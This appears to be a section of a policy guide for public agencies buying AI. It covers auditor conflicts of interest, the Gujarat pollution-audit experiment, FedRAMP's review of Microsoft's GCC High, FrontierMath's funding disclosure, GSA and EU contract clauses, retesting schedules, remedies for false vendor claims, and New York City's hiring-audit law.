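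Neither the accord nor the Illinois law is likely to cover the maker of a benefits-screening tool unless it also develops frontier models. If the tool is built on another company's model, an audit of that company might reveal how it handles dangerous capabilities or security. The audit would not show how often the tool wrongly flags a family's application, so the agency would still have to test the tool on its own cases.

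## Conflicts of interest

A well-qualified auditor with full access to a system may still have reasons to write a favorable report. A conflict of interest is a tie that gives someone a stake in the answer. An agency that can't repeat an assessor's work has to decide how far to rely on it, so it needs to know about these ties. A conflict doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, and many people with conflicts report honestly.

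### Ties that can bend a judgment

Governments can check any assessor for conflicts of interest by asking what it would lose by reporting the opposite result. The examples below are invented and concern the maker of a benefits-screening tool.

| Tie | Example | What the assessor could lose |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee pays | The vendor picks its auditor and decides each year whether to renew the contract | Next year's fee |
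| Advice and audit for one client | A consultancy sells the vendor a $50,000 audit and $500,000 of other work | The larger contract |
| Auditing one's own design | The auditor wrote the vendor's bias checks two years ago | Its reputation for good design |
| Shared investors | One fund owns a quarter of both the vendor and the audit firm | Its owner's goodwill |
| Staff changing sides | The lead auditor used to work for the vendor and still holds its shares | The value of the shares |
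| Funding or free access | An AI developer gives a university lab computing credits and early access to models | The material for its next papers |
| Selling one's own framework | The author of an audit checklist also sells training in it | Customers |

Banning fees that depend on the result helps only a little. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on a favorable finding.

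Their paper is an example of the last tie. Several of its authors work for organizations that evaluate AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and it urges governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI. That would bring such organizations more work. The paper lists the affiliations on its first page, so readers can take them into account.

Non-profits need the same scrutiny. A research institute may take no money from a vendor but depend on a donor who has invested in the vendor's competitor. A campaign group that raises money by warning about benefits algorithms would gain little from reporting that one works well. Evaluators of frontier models also depend on developers for access, which Brundage and colleagues say may put implicit pressure on them to avoid findings that could jeopardize that access. An agency shouldn't dismiss findings because of a group's policy aims,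 but it should ask the group for the data behind them, as it would with a vendor.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India.

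Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a firm that they hired and paid themselves. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. Plants in the study that kept the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000.

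The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
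- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of plants in both groups. Comparing the two sets of readings revealed how far the auditors had departed from the truth:

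| | Auditee chooses and pays | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings within the legal limit in audit reports, compared with re-checks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Airborne-particle readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still misreported some readings, putting far too many just under the limit.

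Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules than at plants that paid them directly. The reform therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell at plants under the new rules, where the average about six months after the last audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers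 had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The researchers tested the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers did not randomize the timing of the bonus, so something else could have changed at the same time. They tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

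### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that every third-party audit market has this conflict, but caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. The comparison with AI is closest where a second team can repeat the measurement. Suppose an auditor tests a screening tool on 400 of an agency's past cases, and the agency repeats 80 of those tests, chosen at random. If the auditor had falsified 20 of the 400 results, the re-check would have about a 1% chance of missing all of them. The agency would need a saved copy of the exact version the auditor tested, or the vendor could blame any difference on an update.

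Re-checks are harder for broad judgments, such as whether a company has a good safety culture. Two honest auditors could disagree about that, so paying them for agreement might teach them to give the expected answer.

The market for AI audits also differs from Gujarat's, where dozens of audit firms all measured the same pollutants with the same methods. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, mostly in specialized groups. An auditor picked at random might know about biological weapons when the main risk is cyberattacks. Makers of narrower tools are more like Gujarat's plants because there are more of them and more firms could test their products.

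Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant for a bad report. An AI audit needs similar consequences, and an agency might impose them by refusing to buy the product. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether companies would accept a levy.

### Paid assessors of cloud security

FedRAMP, the US government's program for reviewing cloud security, is closer to AI procurement, but the evidence is weaker. Its reviews rely partly on outside assessors, whom the company under review hires and pays.

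ProPublica used internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors to examine the assessment of GCC High, a Microsoft product for sensitive data that FedRAMP approved despite its reservations. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors hired by Microsoft, privately told the program in 2020 that getting enough information for a proper assessment was "difficult to impossible". FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on criticism confidentially if they were unwilling to put it in their official reports.

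Kratos, which replaced Coalfire, recommended the product in its official assessment. It told ProPublica that it stood by that recommendation, would never approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and didn't regard its talks with FedRAMP as a back channel. Microsoft said it knew of no back channel and had cooperated with its auditors. Coalfire declined to respond. GSA, which houses FedRAMP, said the payment system creates no inherent conflict for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. It added that assessors should report such problems formally.

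The account of what the assessors said comes from one anonymous source, and nobody measured the product's actual security the way the colleges measured pollution. Still, FedRAMP's decision to ask its paid assessors for their real opinions in private suggests that it didn't fully trust their reports. An agency that read only the official assessment would have missed those opinions. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training.

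Kratos may also have both advised Microsoft and assessed it. In an earlier investigation, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had enlisted the firm to guide it through the initial approvals and to handle annual assessments afterward. If that guidance included advice on how to pass, Kratos was partly assessing its own work.

In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) presents the cloud program as a warning to agencies adopting AI. This seems fair because many AI products reach agencies as cloud services and will depend on the same kind of assessor.

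### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A test's funder can also gain an advantage that outsiders don't know about. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Leading models solved less than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored just over 25%. The public did not learn until that day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

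Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms the following month. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It had access to the problems and to the solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still finalizing as a holdout set. Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It had asked before announcing the benchmark but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

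Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath hadn't known about the arrangement. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized after a contractor complained publicly. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development.

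Neither the apology nor the complaints produced evidence that OpenAI had cheated. But outsiders couldn't confirm a verbal promise, and OpenAI's competitors didn't have the same access. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer objected that even the holdout set was flawed, because OpenAI would own and see its problem statements. A company with the statements could hire mathematicians to solve them.

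Epoch has since become more open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, and that xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model and provided computing credits. Epoch says it signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes all results regardless of performance. Despite xAI's funding, it reported an unflattering score of 2% for Grok 4 on the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page offers paid access to the software that checks solutions to a newer set of unsolved problems, with a commitment not to give any company exclusive access.

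A test can be flawed even when its developer discloses conflicts of interest. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. An agency that checked only who paid for the benchmark would have missed those errors.

### The case for letting the auditee pay

Companies commonly pay for their own audits for practical reasons. A vendor can pay for one audit and show it to fifty states, while fifty separate audits would waste money and the vendor's time. Charging the company that profits from the product is also arguably fairer than charging taxpayers. Public reviewers often lack the money to do the audits themselves. FedRAMP, for example, has about two dozen employees and a yearly budget of $10 million.

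Paid auditors also work under a contract, which can give them access that an outsider would never get. This matters most for frontier AI, where developers' participation in evaluations is largely voluntary.

Reputation may limit the harm, since an auditor known for approving everything is of little use to a vendor that wants to impress careful buyers. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. But that wasn't enough to keep audits there accurate, and reputation depends on buyers finding out which auditors were wrong. Buyers of AI audits rarely can, because contracts and reports are often confidential.

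These arguments support letting the vendor pay for the audit more than they support letting it choose the auditor. An agency could select the auditor, set the scope and receive the report directly, while the vendor pays a fixed fee. The vendor would still have to give the auditor access as a condition of the sale.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it changes | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
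| Disclosure | Readers can allow for the tie or ask for more evidence | Costs little but leaves the tie in place |
| Cooling-off periods | People can't audit a company they have just left, or join one they have just audited | Shrinks a pool of experts that is already small |
| Bans on combined services | Auditors don't assess their own advice or protect a larger contract | The vendor pays two firms, and the second has to learn the system from scratch |
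| Random assignment | Vendors can't shop for a lenient auditor | May match a product with the wrong specialist |
| Pooled fees | The auditor's income doesn't come directly from the company it judges | Somebody has to collect the money, set the fees and run the pool |
| Re-checks | False reports become risky | Adds testing costs and works only for results that a second team can repeat |
| Public auditors | The auditor has no client to please | Taxpayers pay, AI companies offer higher salaries, and politicians may interfere |

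Several of these remedies are weak on their own. In Gujarat, auditors could have accepted a higher fee without doing better work if nobody had checked their readings. Re-checks would have been less effective if plants could still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract.

Brundage and colleagues propose most of these remedies for frontier AI, along with a limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Other fields often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor would need at least seven equally large clients to stay within 15%, which would be difficult for a firm that served only frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit, but let the company's recent employees do narrow technical work on the audit under someone else's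 direction. Using recent employees this way seems a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, provided the audit report names them.

The paper's appendix lists insurers, regulators' pools, industry levies and business customers as parties that could pay for audits instead of the auditee. It recommends none of them because there is too little evidence, but says that payment by insurers or regulators merits particular attention. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which is behind the AIUC-1 certificate. The argument for insurers is still sound up to a point, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But this incentive doesn't cover harms that lead to no claim, and a family that wrongly loses food aid may never sue.

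The paper called for progress on new payment models by the end of 2026. The White House accord sets a year-end deadline for hiring auditors and leaves companies to hire them.

A levy could be small. If a state spent $50 million a year on AI products, a 1% levy would raise $500,000. That might pay for only one basic audit of a frontier developer, but it would probably pay for several tests of narrower tools.

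An agency buying a single product can act without waiting for a levy. It can list several suitable auditors, draw one at random, pay a flat fee and bar that firm from other work for the vendor for two years. If the audit costs $60,000 and half goes to testing, repeating a fifth of the tests adds about $6,000. For longer contracts, Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors who need time to learn a client's affairs could stay more than a year before rotating.

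### Governments' own conflicts

A government can also have a conflict of interest. The UK's technology department wants the country's AI assurance industry to grow, but it also judges the quality of the industry's work. A finding that much of that work was poor would undercut the department's growth plan. The conflict hasn't stopped the department from calling the quality unclear, but a body with no growth target, such as a national audit office, would be better placed to judge it.

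Officials may also defend a product because they chose it. The US Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, before FedRAMP had reviewed it. When FedRAMP moved to end its review in late 2023, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with Microsoft at a meeting and criticized the reviewers, two attendees told ProPublica. Rogers had made the original decision and would have been open to blame if hackers had broken into GCC High without FedRAMP's approval in place. Microsoft said Rogers believed that FedRAMP had improperly dismissed the department's own extensive evaluation. Even if she sincerely held that view, her stake in the outcome may have made her the wrong person to press for approval.

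FedRAMP had a similar problem. Agencies could use the product during the review, so by 2024 rejecting it would have disrupted many of them, and FedRAMP cited this as a reason for approving it. Agencies can avoid this problem by limiting early use to a small trial that they can end without much disruption.

Some officials later work for the companies they dealt with. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. It also hired Lisa Monaco, who as deputy attorney general had launched an effort to pursue contractors with poor cybersecurity. Microsoft's representative in the FedRAMP talks, John Bergin, was a former Army official. The company said there was "absolutely no connection" between Rogers's hiring and the GCC High decisions, and that Monaco doesn't work on federal contracts. ProPublica reported no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced either official. A rule requiring officials to declare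 job talks with a bidder and step aside would still protect both the public and honest officials.

An agency can also ask someone who had no part in the original purchase to judge whether to renew the contract. When it commissions a test, it can commit beforehand to a publication date. The Home Office had its final report on biased facial recognition software for months before the public saw it, and a fixed date would have removed its choice of when to publish.

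### A one-page disclosure form

The same short form can work for vendors' auditors, research institutes, campaign groups and the agency's own evaluators. It should begin by naming the product or framework being assessed and the person responsible for the assessment. That person then states who chose the assessor, who is paying, how much, and whether any payment or future work depends on the result. The form should also name any other assessor that worked on the same product in the past three years and explain why that assessor stopped, since this may reveal that a vendor changed assessors to get a favorable result.

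The next part covers other ties over the same period. The assessor lists any advising, design work or selling it did for the vendor or the vendor's owners or competitors, and gives the share of its income that came from each. It names investors that hold at least 5% of both the assessor and one of those companies. Each member of the team declares past jobs, shares and any current talks about a new job. Non-profits name their largest donors and any of their policy positions that the result could help or hurt. Anyone who recommends a framework says what they would earn if the agency adopted it.

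A third part of the disclosure covers access and control. The assessor lists any free models, data or computing credits it received and says whether the provider could withdraw them. It states who owns the test questions, who saw the questions or answers before the test, and who can delay or change the report. It also says whether it has privately raised any concern that the report leaves out.

The responsible person signs the form and promises to update it within ten days of any change. If a contract forbids an answer, the signer should write "cannot disclose" rather than leave the field blank. Epoch AI could have written "cannot disclose" in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, and readers would have known to ask who else had seen the benchmark problems.

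The agency should leave space beside each tie to record its response, which might be to accept the tie, repeat some of the tests or choose another assessor.

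## Contract terms, repeat testing and remedies for false claims

A vendor whose product passed every test before signing may still owe the agency nothing if the results get worse. Many contracts include a clause that makes the written agreement the whole deal, so a promise from a sales call may not count. Vendors' standard terms also often disclaim accuracy. The agency therefore needs to write the tested claim into the contract as a warranty, a promise that the claim is true, with a remedy if it isn't.

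### From a test result to an obligation

The eight-part claim about the explanation tool, which lists the facts behind each flag, can go into a contract almost unchanged. The agency then attaches money to the results. For a $600,000 contract, with invented figures, the terms might be:

| Stage | Required result | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The tool runs on the agency's systems and keeps complete logs | $120,000 |
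| Acceptance test | At most 20 wrong lists in 400 fresh cases, and at most 10 in 100 that are not in English | $240,000 |
| End of each quarter in the first year | The tool passes a retest | $60,000 each time |

If the tool fails the acceptance test, the vendor might get 30 days to fix it and one more attempt on new cases. With unlimited attempts, a weak tool could eventually pass by luck. A tool with a 20% chance of passing any one test has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three.

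Holding back most of the price is hard on a start-up, which may need the cash to do the work. The agency could pay a small vendor more at the start in exchange for a right to a refund, but that right is worth little if the vendor goes bankrupt.

The agency also needs the means to prove a failure later, so the contract should give it:

- logs of each input, output, model version and date, along with what the caseworker decided
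- notice before every change to the model, and use of the old version until the new one has passed
- permission for outside testers to examine the product, even if the vendor's standard terms forbid it
- the right to publish results, including failures, once the vendor has had two weeks to point out errors

### The GSA clause

At the end of September 2026, GSA issued a contract clause for large language models as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its buying rules before formal rulemaking. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers could use the clause immediately and may add it to existing contracts. It took effect on October 19.

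The clause covers chatbots, agents, document software and similar products that the government buys, if a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover tools that contractors use only internally. It also would not cover a food-aid risk score based on regression, even if a federal agency bought the software.

Will and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describe the main terms:

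- The government may run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses.
- It may suspend use of the model at any time.
- The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes the model less truthful or less capable.
- The contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.
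- The contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and must pass the clause on to those whose AI work involves government data.
- If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs stops at 25% of that order's value. On a $400,000 order, that is $100,000.

The right to test and the right to suspend are worth copying. The notice term is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the contractor recognizing that a change made the model worse. A vendor that measures only average accuracy could honestly miss a rise in errors among Spanish speakers. Seven days is also too short for a serious test, unless the agency can keep using the old version while it tests. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) notes that the clause combines notice of model changes with access to the successor model and testing by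 the buyer, and recommends that private companies copy this structure.

The clause sets no minimum accuracy. It requires contractors only to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. An agency could suspend a chatbot that gets one answer in five wrong, but it might struggle to prove a breach, so it still needs its own warranty with a numerical accuracy threshold.

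### How the clause changed

The first draft, from March 2026, was much broader. It applied to AI that contractors used in performing a contract as well as AI they supplied to the government, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. After objections from industry, GSA published a second draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists some of what it added, including protection for trade secrets, a cap on decommissioning costs, and written notice with a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. More changes followed over the summer:

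| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Contracts in which a language model would process government data | Language-model products that the government buys |
| Truthfulness | Contractors must ensure that models are truthful and nonpartisan | Contractors must make reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the contractor deals with the problem | At any time |
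| Suppliers | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers throughout the supply chain | Subcontractors that handle government data |

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) listed logs among the outputs that belong to the government. The final definition of outputs excludes "technical system-level generated information". This change may address vendors' worries about exposing how their systems work, but it could make testing harder. An agency that needs logs for retesting should ask for them in a separate contract term.

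Companies mainly objected that the drafts held them responsible for things they couldn't control. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called this "irrational" and asked GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia worried that publishers of free models would take on duties for government data they never receive. The final clause largely addresses Nvidia's concern by tying subcontractors' duties to the data. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the June draft's narrower license terms but asked for a phased start and a clearer scope.

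A platform company can't retrain someone else's model, as Palantir points out, but it can test the model on the agency's task before offering it and replace it if it fails. It seems fair to ask whoever sells the product to warrant its results in the agency's own use, and the seller can seek a matching promise from its supplier.

Supporters thought the final version of the GSA clause was a reasonable compromise. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called it a significant improvement that would better protect government data, according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who considers "unbiased AI principles" technically and contractually unworkable, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to them. Corynne McSherry of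 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, supported testing for bias but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. The lack of a definition is a problem for free speech, and it also prevents vendors from testing whether their products comply.

### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) offer public buyers a fuller set of terms. The clauses are a voluntary working document, not an official position. A lighter version exists for less risky systems. Buyers can use the clauses even for software that doesn't legally count as AI, so they could cover a simple risk score.

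The supplier must test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. It must keep the logs under its control for the whole contract and hand them over at the end. The definition of the system's intended purpose includes the supplier's sales materials, which makes it harder for a supplier to disown its advertising.

The buyer may audit the supplier once a calendar year and after any "substantial modification". It may use an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. If the audit finds a breach, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for fixing it, and a supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time, unless the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations.

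These terms are stronger than GSA's on audits, logs and publication, while GSA's allow testing at any time and immediate suspension. Neither set gives numerical performance levels. The EU annex on accuracy leaves a blank space for the agency to describe the required levels, and an agency that describes them vaguely will have detailed audit rights but no clear standard to audit against. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, a critique of the 2025 update, Sanchez-Graells objects that the official commentary gives little help with putting the clauses into practice.

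The definition of a substantial modification also has a gap, because it excludes changes that the supplier planned for in its initial assessment. A vendor that says at the outset that it will retrain its model every month could argue that no retraining triggers an extra audit.

### Why one test is not enough

A vendor's update can improve a product on average but make it worse for some of the people it affects, so each update needs a new test. If the vendor retrains the model every month, the agency would need to run twelve full tests a year. Limiting updates to one per quarter, except for urgent security fixes, makes testing affordable.

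A tool's performance can change even if its software doesn't. Suppose a tool catches 80% of cases with payment errors and wrongly flags 10% of the others. When 10% of cases contain errors, 47% of its flags are right. If the agency simplifies its forms and the error rate falls to 5%, only 30% of the flags are right. The tool still catches 80% of errors, so the vendor hasn't broken a promise about that rate, but caseworkers now spend a larger share of their review time on wrong flags.

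Staff habits also change. Caseworkers who check every flag in the first month may accept most of them by the end of the year. If they overruled 50% of flags at first and now overrule 10%, either the flags have become much better or people have stopped checking. The agency can find out which from the logs and a small sample of reviewed cases.

A reasonable schedule for a benefits-screening tool might look like this:

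| When | What to test | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | A random sample of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged cases, which experienced staff review without seeing the tool's output | Agency |
| Before each update | Old and new versions on the same reserved cases | Vendor |
| After an urgent security fix | The same comparison, within two weeks | Vendor |
| After a change in benefit rules, forms or the mix of applicants | The acceptance test on fresh cases | Agency |
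| When staff overrule flags much more or less often than before | Whether caseworkers notice wrong flags | Agency |
| When complaints or successful appeals rise in one group | Both kinds of error for that group | Agency, with repayment by the vendor if the claim was false |
| Every year | The full acceptance test, by an outside tester that the agency chooses | Agency, with the same repayment rule |

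The party that creates the need for a test pays for it, and the vendor also pays for any test that proves its claims wrong. Charging vendors for every test would be simpler for agencies, but vendors would add the cost to the price or put off useful updates.

The monthly sample is a warning system, so one bad month shouldn't trigger a penalty. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound product has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A bad month should lead to a larger test, whose result can decide the payment.

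### When a claim proves false

The remedies require very different amounts of proof. Details vary by country and contract, but in general:

| Remedy | What the agency has to show |
|---|---|
| Suspension | Under the GSA clause, nothing. Under other contracts, usually a serious risk or a failed test |
| Correction | The product doesn't meet the warranty |
| Refund or withheld payment | The product failed the test that the contract ties to the payment |
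| Termination for default | A serious breach, usually after a chance to fix it |
| Exclusion from later bids | Dishonesty, or a record of seriously poor work |
| False-claims law | The vendor knew that a claim for payment was false, or recklessly ignored the truth, and the falsehood mattered to the decision to pay |
| Consumer-protection law | A misleading statement, often without proof that the company meant to mislead |

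An agency can usually suspend a tool before resolving any dispute about it, which protects applicants while the agency gathers evidence. The agency should make sure its staff can do the work without the tool during a suspension.

### Deloitte's refund in Australia

In 2025 Deloitte, a consultancy, agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee for a report to Australia's employment department. The report, which cost about A$440,000, was an assurance review of a system that automates penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published it, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed references to works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

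The errors were easy to prove because anyone could look up a reference and find that it didn't exist. Nobody had to show that the conclusions were wrong, and the refund didn't settle whether they were. Mistakes in the analysis would have been much harder to prove, especially if the department hadn't kept the underlying data and working papers. Publication also mattered because it allowed someone who worked for neither side to find the errors.

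An agency buying an audit or a research report could require the seller to warrant that every cited source exists and supports the statement it is cited for. Staff can check 30 randomly chosen citations in a day or two, before the agency makes the final payment.

### The Navy contract dispute

A dispute over Microsoft licenses shows how hard it can be to prove a bidder's statement false. In May 2026 the US Navy chose Dell Federal Systems for an agreement worth $11.4 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dell Lacked Eligibility for $11 Billion Cloud Award, Says Suit* (2026). Bidders had to certify that every product on the Navy's list was already on their GSA contract. Minburn Technology Group, a competitor, sued, alleging that Dell's certification was false.

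In August the Court of Federal Claims let the case continue. It found the allegation of misrepresentation against Dell plausible because Dell's official price list offered some product lists only on request, and a letter authorizing sales of Microsoft products named Dell Corp. instead of Dell Federal. The opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *Minburn Technology Group, LLC v. United States* (2026), did not decide whether the allegation was true. The judge ordered the Navy to produce records of changes to Dell's GSA contract.

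Minburn had also searched a government shopping website and found only 11 of the hundreds of required products under Dell's name. The judge refused to consider this, partly because the site changes often and can be out of date. An online AI model can change just as easily, so an agency should keep its dated logs and copies of the vendor's claims from when it relied on them.

The Navy and Dell relied on an earlier ruling that an agency may generally trust a bidder's certification. The judge held that this ruling concerned whether an agency had evaluated a bid properly, not whether the bidder had misrepresented a fact. In Federal News Network's *Winning a government contract may not end scrutiny* (2026), the lawyer Zach Prince urged contractors to keep that distinction in mind. An AI vendor that certifies an error rate could face the same kind of challenge from a losing bidder, even if the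 agency was entitled to trust the certification.

Such challenges often fail. In November 2025 the same court found no misrepresentation in an Energy Department award and refused the challenger's request for more evidence, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Another case depended on the meaning of "exclusive", which the challenger had read too narrowly, according to PubKGroup's *Courts, Boards, & GAO*. The meanings of "accurate" and "explainable" are open to the same dispute unless the bid defines them.

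### Ending the contract and going to court

Serious faults may not be enough to justify termination for default. The US Army proved serious deficiencies in how a roofing company ran its contract, but still lost because it failed to justify ending the contract, according to Law360's *Board Says Army Didn't Show Contract Ax Was Justified*. But an appeals court upheld the Navy's right to terminate in a dispute over a contractor's staffing failures, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Law360's *High Court Denies Review Of Navy Contract Termination Suit*. An AI contract can reduce this uncertainty by specifying that two failed retests in a row are grounds for termination.

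Excluding a vendor from later bids is drastic, and in the US it usually lasts no more than three years. A factual record of failed tests can have some of the same effect, because other agencies can weigh it when the vendor bids again.

The US False Claims Act allows the federal government to recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. A failed test doesn't prove that the vendor knew its claim was false. Internal emails or an employee who saw the company hide bad results would be much better evidence, and the law rewards employees who come forward. The government can also weaken its own case by continuing to pay in full when it knows about a violation, which the Supreme Court held in 2016 is strong evidence that the violation didn't matter to it. An agency that discovers a false claim should object in writing and get legal advice before paying the next invoice.

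Regulators or attorneys general usually bring consumer-protection cases, which may end without any money for the buyer. Pieces Technologies agreed to disclose more about its metrics, and the proposed Evolv settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. An agency that wants its money back is better off with a refund term in its own contract.

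## New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City was the first place in the United States to require employers to have their hiring software audited for bias. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) took effect in January 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5 of that year. The law specifies the calculation an auditor must do but leaves most other choices to employers, vendors and auditors, so it is an early test of how much a mandatory private audit can achieve when they have that much discretion.

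### What the law requires

Employers and employment agencies may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results and the date they began using the tool. They must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The law mainly covers jobs based at an office in the city, and it applies to early screening even if a person makes the final decision.

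The law covers a tool only if the employer relies heavily on its score, ranking or recommendation. Under DCWP's rules, this means relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or letting it overrule other conclusions, including those of human recruiters.

The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it can't be employed by the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. DCWP doesn't approve auditors, and the law doesn't require accreditation. A vendor can commission an audit of its own tool for several customers to share, so auditors still face the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the company they audit.

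Employers, not vendors, are liable for violations. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

### The impact ratio

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 80 of the men (40%) and 60 of the women (30%). The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate, so the women's impact ratio is 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75. That is below the customary four-fifths threshold of 0.80. The tool would have met the threshold if it had advanced four more women.

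The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

Local Law 144 doesn't penalize an employer for a ratio of 0.75. The employer must publish the ratio but can keep using the tool. Discrimination laws still apply, and the New York City Commission on Human Rights handles complaints under the city's discrimination law. However, a low ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

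A high ratio doesn't prove much either. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would usually score close to 1.00 if enough people applied, but would be useless for finding good employees. The calculation also ignores disability, age and pregnancy, so a tool that marked down applicants with speech impairments could have perfect ratios.

The median can hide differences too. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that the median-based impact ratio can't reliably detect bias because it doesn't compare groups across the whole range of scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men, an employer that interviews only the top 20 will see no women. The researchers worked for Holistic AI, a company that conducts these audits.

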